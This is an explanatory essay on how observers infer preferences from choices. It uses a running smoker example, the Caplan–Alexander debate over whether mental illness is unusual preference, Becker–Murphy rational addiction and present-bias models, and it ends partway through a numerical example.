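# Apparent irrationality, misread preferences, and the power of persuasion over considered interests

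## Choices, preferences and considered interests

Economists, psychologists and philosophers mostly infer what people want from what people say and do, but the two often conflict. People pay every month for subscriptions they never use, or send their savings to a stranger who turns out to be a swindler. Researchers disagree about how to describe such behaviour and how much of it other people can cause.

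A good running example is a smoker who tells her doctor in the morning that she wants to quit, then buys another pack in the evening.

She is an ordinary case. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues used a national household survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded in staying off cigarettes for at least six months. The share who had tried was similar in 2024, at 54.9%, according to ODPHP, the federal office that tracks national health targets.

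The evening purchase may mean that she prefers smoking and that what she says is misleading, since it is awkward to tell a doctor that you like cigarettes and plan to carry on. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that much of what psychiatrists call illness is unusual preference. He says that few alcoholics admit that they put drink first, because professing regret is an excellent way to avoid blame and punishment. Survey answers can be misleading for the same reason, and VanFrank and colleagues warn that some of their respondents may have said what sounded respectable. But the distortion would have to be large, because half of the smokers also reported that they had tried to stop.

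Or she has a false belief. Perhaps she thinks that after twenty years the damage is done and quitting would gain her nothing.

Or her self-control fails. She means what she tells the doctor, but at six o'clock she gives the craving more weight than she did when she made the plan. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias". Even Caplan allows that present-bias models might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but he denies that they fit the heavy user who only wants people to leave him alone.

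A fourth possibility is that she has no settled preference. Some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is asked influences the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes this view alongside more orthodox ones. On this view, she forms one answer at the surgery and another at the shop counter, and had neither in mind beforehand.

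Finally, someone may have influenced her. VanFrank and colleagues list marketing and product design among the things that affect quitting, and their figures on menthol cigarettes give this some support. Menthol smokers were more likely than others to want to quit (72.2% against 65.4%) and to try (57.3% against 50.4%), yet they succeeded at about the same rate. But menthol smokers also used treatment less, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the product or its advertising.

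Several of these can be true of her at once. An advertisement might work by giving her a false belief, or by putting a pack in front of her when her resolve is weakest.

### Preference, belief and constraint

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. A smoker who says "I want to quit" and then buys cigarettes hasn't stated a preference in this sense, because she can want both to quit and to smoke, and neither desire shows which she ranks higher. Her ranking also depends on which options she is comparing. She may prefer being a non-smoker to being a smoker, and still prefer smoking tonight to a night of withdrawal. In that case, her words and her purchase don't conflict.

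A person's beliefs are what she takes to be true, and they determine what she does as much as her preferences do. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. If he believed the office had coffee, he might well stay there, even though he would want coffee just as much.

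A constraint limits what a person can do, whatever they want. In Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan gives the example that real sickness lowers both your ability and your desire to work, whereas being "sick of your job" lowers only the desire. Some of the smoker's constraints are easy to identify. Treatment helps people quit, but in 2022 only 20 state programmes of Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, covered it comprehensively and without barriers. Craving is much harder to classify. Caplan would call it a preference, but many people who have tried to quit would disagree.

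Simple arithmetic shows how the same act can come from different combinations of causes. Suppose another year of smoking is worth *V* to a woman, she would lose *L* on the same scale from a serious illness, and she believes that the year adds *p* to her chance of that illness. If she weighs this coolly, she buys cigarettes when *V* > *pL*. In this example, *L* is 100 (all the numbers are invented).

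- Ann gets 30 units of enjoyment and believes the added risk is 20%. She buys, since 30 is more than 20.
- Beth gets only 10 and believes the added risk is 5%. She buys, since 10 is more than 5.
- Carol gets 10 and believes the added risk is 20%, so on those figures she would stop. But withdrawal would cost her another 15. Stopping means giving up 25 to avoid a loss of 20, and she buys.

The shopkeeper sees three women each buy a pack of cigarettes. Suppose the true figure is 20% and someone tells them all so. Ann and Carol keep smoking, and Beth quits. A good drug for withdrawal would let Carol quit but do nothing for Ann. So it matters in practice which woman is at the counter, and no one can tell which from the sale alone.

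### What a purchase reveals

Economists have reasonably started from purchases anyway, because they can observe them. By the 1930s many distrusted "utility", the quantity of satisfaction that people were supposed to maximise, because nobody could measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". This led to the idea of revealed preference, which an observer ascribes to a person by assuming that they chose what they most wanted from the options open to them. If the smoker bought the pack when she could have kept her money, she revealed a preference for the pack.

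*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) separates three current uses of the phrase "revealed preference", which differ greatly in strength. The phrase can name a research programme that builds tools for working out rankings from choices and predicting new choices from those rankings. It can mean that choices are the only evidence economists should use. In its strongest use, it means that a preference, in economics, is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Someone who holds this last view can't ask, as an economist, whether a smoker who always buys cigarettes really prefers to quit, because the view allows her no preference beyond the pattern in her choices.

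The standard objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck retells the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she takes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict her later choices badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, gives a good reply by including the belief in the description of the options. An economist can then model Sam as choosing among the options as she saw them, while still treating preference itself as a matter of behaviour. Thoma grants that this brings mental states into the theory to a limited extent. For the smoker, the concession is a large one. If her options are "smoke, with the damage already done" and "quit, with the damage already done", no one can identify them from her purchases without finding out what she believes.

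### Consistency

If we learn little from single choices, we might learn more from patterns of choice. In economics, a person usually counts as rational if they act as though they were maximising one stable utility function across many choices (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024, *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*). The simplest check on this is transitivity. In *GARP for Kids*, an experiment on how rationality changes with age, this means that a person who picks A over B and B over C must also pick A over C, unless they are indifferent.

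Suppose the smoker, offered two things at a time, chooses cigarettes over a vape and a vape over nicotine gum. Transitivity then requires her to choose cigarettes over gum, but she chooses the gum. Her choices now form a cycle, and a shopkeeper who knows this can make money from her. She walks in with a pack of cigarettes and accepts his offer to swap the pack and ten cents for gum. He then offers the vape for the gum and ten cents, and the cigarettes for the vape and ten cents. She leaves with the pack she brought in and thirty cents less. This is the "money pump", the best-known argument that rational preferences must be transitive. It assumes that she will pay something for the next swap no matter what she has already paid, but a real customer would probably become suspicious by the third.

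Outside the laboratory, economists test for circular preferences by looking at which baskets of goods people buy as prices change. For example, suppose cigarettes cost $10 a pack and gum costs $5 in week one, and a shopper buys two packs of cigarettes and one of gum for $25. She could have bought one pack of cigarettes and two of gum for $20, so her choice reveals that she ranks the first basket higher. In week two the prices swap, and she buys the second basket for $25 when the first would have cost $20, which reveals the opposite ranking. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have had the same goods for $40 instead of $50.

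Samuelson's weak axiom rules out contradictions like this one, between a pair of baskets. The generalised axiom also rules out longer circles. It matters because Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function if and only if it satisfies the generalised axiom. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that someone who satisfies the weak axiom but not the generalised one may still be able to rank every pair of baskets, though her ranking can't be transitive.

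Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, examined records of household food spending and found many violations. They then calculated how much money a trader could extract from each one. The amounts were mostly small, and once they allowed for error in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

None of this shows that consistent people choose well. A smoker who chooses cigarettes over every alternative, every day, until they kill her is perfectly consistent. So is Beth, with her false belief about the risk, as long as she always acts on it. The tests can also miss wasted money. Suppose a woman buys two packs in a week when they cost $10 each and one pack in a week when they cost $5 each. Her choices are consistent, because two packs would have cost more than she spent in the cheap week. But she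 paid $25 for three packs that would have cost $20 if she had bought one in the expensive week and two in the cheap week. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) uses a case like this to distinguish passing the test from spending sensibly.

Inconsistency can be harmless. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl and takes nothing, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Adding the orange seems to reverse her ranking of the apple and nothing, which breaks the weak axiom, although she is only avoiding taking the last piece of fruit. Another visitor happily stays for tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option tells him something about the host. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from cases like the apple that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking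 at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she follows. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

Other circular preferences do real harm. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a pain-causing device in his body, controlled by a dial with a thousand steps above zero. Each week he can turn the dial up one step in exchange for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. No step hurts noticeably more than the last, so he keeps turning until he would give back the whole fortune to return to zero. Many people come to smoke for thirty years in much the same way, because no single cigarette does them noticeable harm.

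Consistency also does not look much like a fixed trait that sets good choosers apart. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), people's consistency scores in experiments did not correlate with their scores in supermarket purchases, though scores on different experimental tasks correlated moderately with one another.

### Considered interests

Amartya Sen complained in 1977, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that economists give a person one preference ranking and expect it to describe her choices, her welfare, her interests and her idea of what she should do. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" For a smoker it plainly can't, because what she buys differs from what would be good for her. Discussing that gap without simply imposing a doctor's opinion on her requires a standard that is still her own.

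The usual candidate is what she would want under better conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson defined a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and making no errors of reasoning. Considered interests are a close relative: what a person would want for their own life if informed, calm and given time to reflect. The restriction to her own life is there because people also have preferences about strangers, justice and the fate of their country, and satisfying those may do nothing for them personally. (Philosophers have built full theories of a person's good on this idea, with their own troubles.)

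The definition leaves open whether the smoker's considered interest is to quit. Ann, who enjoys cigarettes a great deal and understands the risk correctly, might think it over for a month and go on smoking. The definition is also hard to apply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there seems to be no easy way to work out what a person would prefer under ideal conditions from her actual preferences and circumstances. Ann's statement to the doctor and her purchase are both some evidence, but she made neither under Arneson's conditions.

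Behaviour like the smoker's raises two questions. The first is whether it shows a mistake, an unusual preference that observers misread, or no settled preference at all. The second is how far someone else can push her against her considered interests. People often argue about the second without having settled the first, but anyone who claims that a tobacco company overrode her considered interests must first say what they were. If she is Ann, the advertisement may only have told her where to find something she wanted. If she is Beth, and she thinks the risk is 5% because of the advertisement, the charge looks much stronger. The same requirement applies to the doctor, because frightening Ann into quitting with an inflated figure may also push her against her considered interests.

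## The view that strange choices reveal unusual preferences

The simplest account of the woman who buys cigarettes every evening is that she likes smoking more than she dislikes its drawbacks. Some economists start from this account as a matter of method. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should never settle for saying that someone's tastes are odd or have changed, but should keep looking for a difference in prices, incomes or circumstances. An appeal to taste or irrationality can explain any choice. If an economist says that a man gave up whisky because he went off it, or because he is irrational, no observation could prove the economist wrong, and the explanation doesn't help predict what the man will do next.

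Stigler and Becker applied the rule to music, which people often want more of after listening to a lot of it. They argued that listening builds up knowledge, so a practised listener gets more enjoyment from the same concert. Her desire for enjoyment stays the same, even though her taste seems to have changed.

Bryan Caplan thinks that tastes differ enormously from person to person, and he argued against Stigler and Becker on this point in a 2003 article. But he agrees with them that economists don't need one theory for ordinary people and another for people who behave strangely.

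### Szasz on diagnosis

Caplan took much of his argument from Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent more than forty years attacking his own profession. Szasz called mental illness a myth. He accepted that people drink themselves to death or believe that the FBI is following them, but he argued that a psychiatrist who diagnoses such a person makes an ethical judgement and presents it as a medical one. He compared bodily illness to a broken television, and what psychiatrists call mental illness to a programme the viewer dislikes.

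The best evidence for this is the American Psychiatric Association's vote in 1973 to stop listing homosexuality as a mental illness. Psychiatrists' moral opinions had changed, or at least the opinions they would voice in public, but no new experiment had refuted the old view. When asked whether fetishism and voyeurism might come off the list too, Robert Spitzer, who headed the association's committee on classification, said he hadn't thought about it much, perhaps because voyeurs and fetishists "have not yet organized themselves and forced us to do that". This is good evidence that one diagnosis rested on moral disapproval, but much weaker evidence about schizophrenia or depression.

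Szasz also thought that psychiatrists underrate how much people vary. Some people become monks and others climb mountains, though most of us can't imagine wanting to do either. When an observer can't understand a desire, the fault may therefore be the observer's. The economist Deirdre McCloskey spent two short periods in hospital against her will when psychiatrists could not understand why she wanted to transition. She later wrote that nobody demands a reason for liking peach ice cream.

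Szasz argued that the label "ill" is misleading but survives because, when members of a family want incompatible things, it excuses the person who behaves badly and justifies the relatives who want to restrain him.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan restates Szasz in the terms of consumer theory, which explains people's choices by their preferences and the constraints they face. Physical illness tightens the constraints by reducing what people are able to do. A healthy woman with 24 hours to divide between walking and resting covers a certain distance for every hour of rest she gives up. With flu she covers less distance in an hour and may collapse after a few hours. A stroke cuts the number of words she can speak in a minute. Illness may also change her preferences, since an upset stomach makes fizzy drinks more attractive, but Caplan thinks that nobody can be physically ill without losing some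 ability.

Caplan then asks what ability an alcoholic has lost, and finds none. The alcoholic could leave the bottle on the shelf, so Caplan describes him as someone who wants alcohol unusually strongly. He calls such preferences "extreme", meaning that few people share or approve of them, that they have large consequences, and that they are otherwise orderly. He adds that people with mental disorders usually have more definite preference rankings than the rest of us, so a test for circular choices would not single them out.

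Some cases are hard to classify. People have a little control over their heartbeat, but no one can slow it to ten beats a minute. Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for such cases: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If a man stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If the gun makes no difference, he probably can't stop, though he might prefer to die. A paralysed man, for example, couldn't walk even at gunpoint. Caplan points out that milder incentives also change behavior. People buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and in trials many heavy users stop in return for moderate payments.

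Caplan applies this test to the diagnoses. The American psychiatric manual he used gave four signs of substance abuse: neglecting duties at work or home, using the substance where it is dangerous, getting into trouble with the law, and continuing to use it despite quarrels with other people. Caplan reads each as a consequence that the drinker is willing to accept. None of the four shows that the drinker's choices contradict one another. Caplan also gives little weight to any regret the drinker claims to feel.

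Caplan redescribes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. The diagnostic manual lists forgetfulness as a symptom, and Caplan replies that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. This proves little, because a boy with a poor memory would also remember best the things he thinks about all day.

Delusions seem harder to explain as preferences because they are beliefs, but Caplan argues that people also have preferences about what to believe. The manual does not count beliefs that a person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, as delusions, however improbable they are. Caplan thinks that religious believers reason well about most things but relax their standards where a belief gives them comfort or a sense of importance. A lonely man who believes that the FBI is tapping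 his phone may be doing the same, because the FBI's attention would mean that he is important.

Caplan's main example is John Nash, a mathematician diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia. Nash described his recovery as partly a decision to reject certain lines of thought, and compared it to dieting. Even while he thought of himself as a godlike figure, he behaved moderately to stay out of hospital. Some psychiatric hospitals have rewarded patients for good behaviour with tokens they could exchange for snacks or magazines, and the patients then talked about their delusions less often. Caplan argues that someone who couldn't help believing himself all-powerful would not bother to earn these tokens.

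He makes an exception for genuine hallucinations, which he counts as constraints because you can't make yourself see a blank wall where your computer is, even with a gun to your head. But he suspects that many people who report hallucinations are describing their own thoughts in an unusual way.

On this view, evidence from genetics and brain scans can't show that a preference is really a constraint, because every preference has some basis in the brain. If nuns turned out to have distinctive brain chemistry, we would not conclude that being a nun is an illness.

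### Rational addiction

Caplan takes the drinker's taste for alcohol as given. He doesn't explain why a woman who smoked for fun at eighteen needs a pack a day at forty. Becker and Kevin Murphy tried to explain this in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) without supposing that her underlying tastes change or her reasoning fails.

In their model, her enjoyment at any time, *u*(*c*, *y*, *S*), depends on how much she smokes now (*c*), what else she consumes (*y*), and a stock (*S*) that past smoking has built up and that partly fades with time. She chooses how much to smoke over her whole life to maximise her total enjoyment, with later years counting for less. A larger stock makes her worse off overall, because her health suffers and her body gets used to nicotine. But it also makes the next cigarette worth more to her, because going without is harder. Past smoking increases present smoking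 if this second effect outweighs the extra harm she foresees.

In a simple version with invented numbers, a year of smoking adds 1 to the stock of past smoking and half the stock fades each year, so a lifelong smoker's stock settles at 2. A year of smoking raises her well-being by 4, plus 2 for each unit of stock. Each unit of stock also lowers her well-being by 5 a year, whether she smokes or not.

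- A beginner with no stock gets 4 this year if she smokes and 0 if she doesn't.
- A long-term smoker with a stock of 2 gets 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 if she smokes and −10 if she doesn't.

The long-term smoker is worse off than someone who never started, but a year's smoking is worth 8 to her and only 4 to the beginner. Suppose she values each year at 85% of the one before. If she smokes forever, she loses 2 a year, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.85), or about 13. If she quits, she loses 10 in the first year and half as much each year after that, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.425), or about 17, so she keeps smoking.

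Yet the same woman would never have chosen to start. With a stock of zero, a lifetime of smoking is worth about −3 to her, and never smoking is worth 0. If she were forced to smoke for a year, her stock would reach 1, and continuing would then be better for her than quitting. She would wish that year had never happened, even though she had made no mistake at any point. A more patient woman, who valued each year at 95% of the one before, would quit even with a stock of 2.

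This is an achievement because it shows that someone can regret having started and still want to go on. The model is worse at explaining a smoker who plans to quit on Monday and then doesn't. The woman in the model carries out her plans unless she learns something new, but most smokers who try to quit fail.

The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model looks ahead. Smoking today makes smoking next year more attractive, so if she expects a large tax rise next year, she should cut down now. A smoker who ignored the future would wait until the price went up. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), using cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. Using prices to separate cause from coincidence, they found that sales in one year depended on sales in the following year as well as the previous one, and concluded that smokers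 look ahead. They also estimated that a permanent 10% price rise would cut smoking by about 4% at first and 7.5% in the long run.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst ran the same kind of test on milk, eggs and oranges, and all three came out as rationally addictive. Total sales of most products change slowly, so sales in any year resemble sales in the years on either side, whether or not anyone craves the product. Auld and Grootendorst used simulated data to show that when sales change slowly, the test tends to find addiction where there is none. Its result for cigarettes is therefore weak evidence of rational addiction.

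Better data wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found evidence that smokers respond to tax increases before the increases take effect. But their model of smokers with present bias predicts the same response, because a smoker who knows she will have weak self-control next year still has reason to consider next year's prices.

### Alexander's objections

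Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the fullest criticism of Caplan in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015). He compares Alice, who has depression and ADHD, with Bob, an executive who is training for the Boston Marathon and has caught flu. This week both go home early, can't concentrate and lie in bed, though both would like to be working. Caplan says that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, yet they behave the same way. Even the cause may be similar, since on one theory depression is a misfiring of the immune response that makes sick people rest.

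Caplan replied on Econlib in 2020 that his gun test does distinguish them. As an example, he said that he can't bench-press his usual weight when he has flu.

This defence is weak, and Alexander (2020) rebuts it in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*. People dread flu because it makes them feel too ill to do anything, not because it reduces how much they can bench-press, and under the gun test, feeling too ill to do anything is a preference. Alexander once had a form of shingles that itched badly without a visible rash. He would have stopped scratching with a gun to his head, so Caplan's test would class his scratching as a preference. It would also class a migraine sufferer's retreat to a dark room as a preference. Caplan could reply that the pain of a migraine is itself a constraint, because nobody can decide not to feel it, but then he would have to treat sadness and craving as constraints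 too.

#### Patients who ask for help

If mental illness is a label for people whose preferences others dislike, few of the people labeled should seek psychiatric treatment. Alexander estimates that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients and about half of psychiatric inpatients are there by choice. He also describes a man he treated involuntarily, who used to scream that he had friends in the government who would have Alexander killed. After two weeks on antipsychotic drugs, the man thanked him, and as far as Alexander knows, he still takes them. Because these drugs are often unpleasant, someone who preferred being psychotic would be unlikely to keep taking them.

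On Econlib, Caplan asked what would be different if a patient said he was tired of his self-destructive *preferences* and wanted help with them. He noted that much therapy tells people they can make better choices.

Caplan set out the idea behind this reply in 2019. Some people carry a gene that makes coriander leaves taste bad. They didn't choose the gene and might wish they didn't have it, but they are able to eat coriander and strongly prefer not to. In the same way, an alcoholic can dislike his own priorities. Caplan says he would bet that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He calls this wish a "meta-preference", a preference about which preferences to have, and thinks almost everyone has some that go unsatisfied. For example, most people would like to be less lazy, but they aren't ill because of it.

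The most important concession in the exchange came in 2020, when Caplan admitted that his original article had neglected people who wish for different preferences. Once he grants that many alcoholics would press the button, he can still treat their drinking as evidence of what they prefer tonight, but not of what they would want for their lives if they had time to reflect.

Alexander built his alternative on the same distinction. He calls the preferences a person endorses "goals" and the ones she would rather not have "urges". In his example, someone uses a machine to give Caplan a strong urge to slap himself. Caplan takes no pleasure in the slapping and loses his job and his friends over it. Alexander thinks Caplan would reasonably want to smash the machine and that the rest of us should help him.

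Caplan has a good answer to the button argument. He bets that most gay men in 1960 would have pressed a button that made them straight, and he thinks many gay teenagers would press it today. If wanting to be rid of a desire made it an illness, homosexuality would have been an illness in 1960. Alexander admits the difficulty and adds that a person of normal weight who longs to be as thin as a model has an unwelcome urge to eat, which isn't an illness either.

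A reader who commented on Caplan's post suggested a way to distinguish the two cases. A gay man of 1960 who moved to an island where nobody minded would no longer want the button. Many smokers probably still would, because smoking would still harm their lungs. So it matters whether someone wants to lose a desire because of its own effects or because other people disapprove of it.

#### The man who relapses

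Caplan's claim about regret is plausible for a drinker who apologises to his boss, but less so for the man in Alexander's example. He drinks for years, hits rock bottom, gets sober and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. Then he has a terrible day and gets drunk. He is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. Doctors save him, and he goes back to his meetings. If he secretly preferred drinking all along, then he attended years of meetings and attempted suicide as a pretence to excuse one night that hardly anyone would have blamed him for, which is hard to believe.

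Replying on Econlib, Caplan wrote that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that people offer it without feeling dishonest, much as they say "I can't come to your party" when they mean that they don't want to. He also gave the example of Judas, who hanged himself out of guilt after betraying Jesus, but whom nobody considers ill.

The example of Judas shows that remorse isn't a symptom, but only if his remorse was sincere. Caplan originally claimed, however, that drinkers profess regret to avoid punishment. If the relapsed man's remorse is as real as Judas's, an observer should treat what he says about his drinking as evidence.

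Alexander also pointed to Caplan's concession that models of present bias, or of several competing selves, might fit some drug users who want to quit. Alexander thought this conceded nearly the whole argument, since most people with these disorders want to be rid of them. Caplan denied holding any such view. He said his point was that these models lead to an odd result, because an addict who feels no conflict would count as well. He added that if divided selves mattered much in practice, stickK, a company that helps people commit to their own goals, would be huge rather than a "rounding error".

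#### What a threat shows

Everyone in this exchange accepts that many alcoholics would put down the glass at gunpoint, but they disagree about what that shows. Alexander treats the brain as comparing the strength of competing plans and carrying out the strongest, an idea he takes from research on lampreys. He illustrates it with made-up numbers. A man's wish to stay sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink 200, so he drinks. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Alcoholics Anonymous gives him sober friends whose respect he wants to keep, which raises the wish to 120. Therapy and a warning from his boss raise it to 150, but he still drinks. He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads a book about self-control. These raise the wish to 190, and he stops. A few months later a friend dies and he gives up the meetings. The urge rises to 200 and the wish falls to 170, so he relapses.

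Threatening someone with a gun gives him an overwhelming reason to resist a craving, so it changes what he does. Alexander's and Caplan's models both predict that a craving can be outweighed, so the gun test can't favour one over the other. It also can't distinguish between smokers with different reasons for smoking. Ann enjoys smoking, Beth misjudges the risk, and Carol dreads withdrawal, but all three would drop their cigarettes at gunpoint. Their obedience rules out only the idea that smoking is like a reflex.

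Kevin Corcoran, who once took Caplan's economics courses, argued on Econlib in 2023 that the test tacitly assumes people can do at any time, and for the rest of their lives, whatever they can do under a mortal threat. He mentions mothers who lift cars off their trapped children. It would be odd to say that such a mother could have lifted 500 pounds at the gym the week before but chose not to.

Caplan's best reply is that a diabetic may respond to incentives by losing weight, but that this takes months. He says the threat "I'm divorcing you unless you stop drinking right now" can work, whereas "stop being diabetic right now" is silly. This separates drinking from diabetes, but it works less well for some of the other conditions he discusses. A reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital described a depressed patient who badly wanted to go home. The doctor had promised to sign the papers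 once the patient could have a conversation without crying, and it took several more days for the patient to manage fifteen minutes.

Alexander tried something similar with patients whose schizophrenia made them drift from topic to topic or string words together by their sound. He told them he was more likely to let them out if they could speak coherently, but they couldn't. These are anecdotes, but by Caplan's own test they point to constraints. Caplan's 2020 reply discusses delusions and hallucinations but doesn't mention disordered speech.

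The argument about delusions is more evenly balanced. Alexander says that he sincerely believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would deny it at once to avoid electric shocks. So a patient who hides a delusion to get out of hospital may still hold it. Caplan replies that if Nash had really believed he was godlike, he would have expected to walk out whenever he liked and had no reason to hide the belief. This assumes that deluded people work out all the consequences of their delusions, when even ordinary people often fail to do so with their own beliefs.

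### The exchange in 2023

In 2023 Caplan returned to the subject in a post called "The Szaszian Fork". Alexander had written that no list of mental disorders could be free of politics. Caplan argued that Alexander must therefore accept either that mental illnesses are only preferences or that homosexuality is a mental illness. To avoid the problem, Caplan proposed the rule "No preference is a disease."

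Alexander argued in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* that calling any condition a disease, even cancer, combines facts with values. We don't notice the value judgment with cancer because nobody wants to cough up blood and die, and making that judgment doesn't imply that cancer is voluntary.

Alexander also complained that Caplan had never answered his main arguments, and added a new one about gradients. Suppose Alexander can run about five kilometres before he has to stop. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another, and he manages it. The demon repeats the threat and he gets to seven. He staggers on to 7.1 to save his whole family, and collapses at 7.2. On Caplan's account, he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 kilometres and was unable to run the next hundred metres. Yet the difficulty was of the same kind throughout and only got worse.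 Similarly, when you hold your breath, you feel at each moment that you could last another second, but no reward would get you to three minutes.

Alexander's last argument was that some people really do choose the gun. A severely depressed person may shoot himself because he can't face going on, and a psychotic man may keep attacking police officers who have told him that they will fire. Caplan can call these preferences too. Corcoran reported on Econlib that Caplan's footnote says a failure to respond to incentives "does not imply involuntariness", though it leaves that possibility open. Caplan had made the same allowance in 2006 for people who would rather die than change, so this wasn't a new exception. But the allowance makes his test one-sided, because a response to the gun supports his view and a failure to respond doesn't count decisively against it.

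Both men now hold narrower positions than the titles of their work suggest. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan says he doesn't regard mental illness as a false category and claims only that strange preferences usually fit the facts better. He also accepts that psychiatrists lock up far fewer people than they once did. Alexander agreed in 2015 that neurobiology alone can't refute Caplan, and has since said there is no clean line between goals and urges.

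By 2023 Alexander was placing migraine, depression, homosexuality and liking Pepsi more than Coke on a single scale. He says that whether we call something on it a preference or a constraint should depend on factors such as how easily the person can satisfy the desire, whether she is content to have it, and whether society finds it normal. Szasz would probably have agreed with the last factor, but Alexander's clearest example doesn't depend on social norms. People with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, feel such severe hunger that some have used a drill to take the door off a locked refrigerator. One seventeen-year-old ate so much at a family party that his stomach ruptured and he died. His hunger differed only in degree from an ordinary desire for pizza, but it would be perverse to say that he got what he wanted.

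Caplan's view is strongest for the drinker who feels no conflict, says he is drinking himself to death and tells everyone to go away. Alexander grants that such a man is in some sense rational, but suspects that many of these drinkers are escaping from something else, such as traumatic memories, and refuse help because they expect to lose the alcohol and get nothing in return. He thinks many would take another way of coping "in a heartbeat" if someone offered them one that worked as well.

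## The view that choices often contain mistakes

Caplan and Alexander argue mainly about people whose lives are going badly wrong. Behavioural economists, who bring findings from psychology into economics, think that everyone makes predictable errors in pursuing their own aims. They also think that an observer who understands the error can sometimes work out what the person was aiming at.

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue against the assumption that people almost always choose better for themselves than anyone else could. They say it is either true by definition, and so uninteresting, or testable and false. For example, a chess novice who plays an expert loses because he picks bad moves, and a few hints would help him. Sunstein and Thaler expect people to choose well where they have experience, as with ice-cream flavours, and less well among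 medical treatments or investments.

But everyone agrees that the novice wants to win, so an observer can call his move a mistake without asking him anything. The smoker's aims are in dispute, so the argument from chess applies to her only if someone can find out what they are.

### Four kinds of mistake

Some mistakes come from false beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B does nothing for his type of pneumonia, but medicine A would work. Harsanyi says that Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A, because he would want A if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Beth, who smokes because she thinks the risk is 5% when it is 20%, is in the same position.

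Other mistakes come from inattention. Many American visitors to Britain get hurt, and some die, because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that these visitors know the traffic comes from the right. A leaflet about British roads would tell them nothing new, though a sign at the kerb might save them.

People can also reason badly when they have the facts. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise much of behavioural economics, but they accept that this can reasonably be called a mistake, since anyone would rather pay less for the same electricity.

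The fourth kind is a failure of self-control. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin ask us to imagine choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. But on 1 April, most of us would put the work off, even though it would then take an hour longer.

Ron would ask for medicine A as soon as his doctor explained the facts. The pedestrian would jump back if someone shouted, and the customer would switch tariffs if a friend did the sums. But the person who puts off the work already knows it will take an extra hour, and telling him again may change nothing, so it is much harder to say he has made a mistake.

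### Present bias in numbers

Economists usually describe this kind of reversal with a simple formula. Write *u*₀ for how good today is, *u*₁ for tomorrow, and so on. A person with present bias chooses whatever gives the highest value of

*u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

Here *δ* represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the value of things a little more for each day of waiting. The number *β*, which is below one, represents present bias and reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion.

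Suppose a smoker has no ordinary impatience (*δ* = 1) but gives the future half the weight she gives the present (*β* = 0.5). Smoking a pack of cigarettes today brings her 6 units of pleasure today and 10 units of harm tomorrow, in poorer health and regret. Her beliefs about both numbers are correct.

- This evening, the pack scores 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. That is better than nothing, so she smokes.
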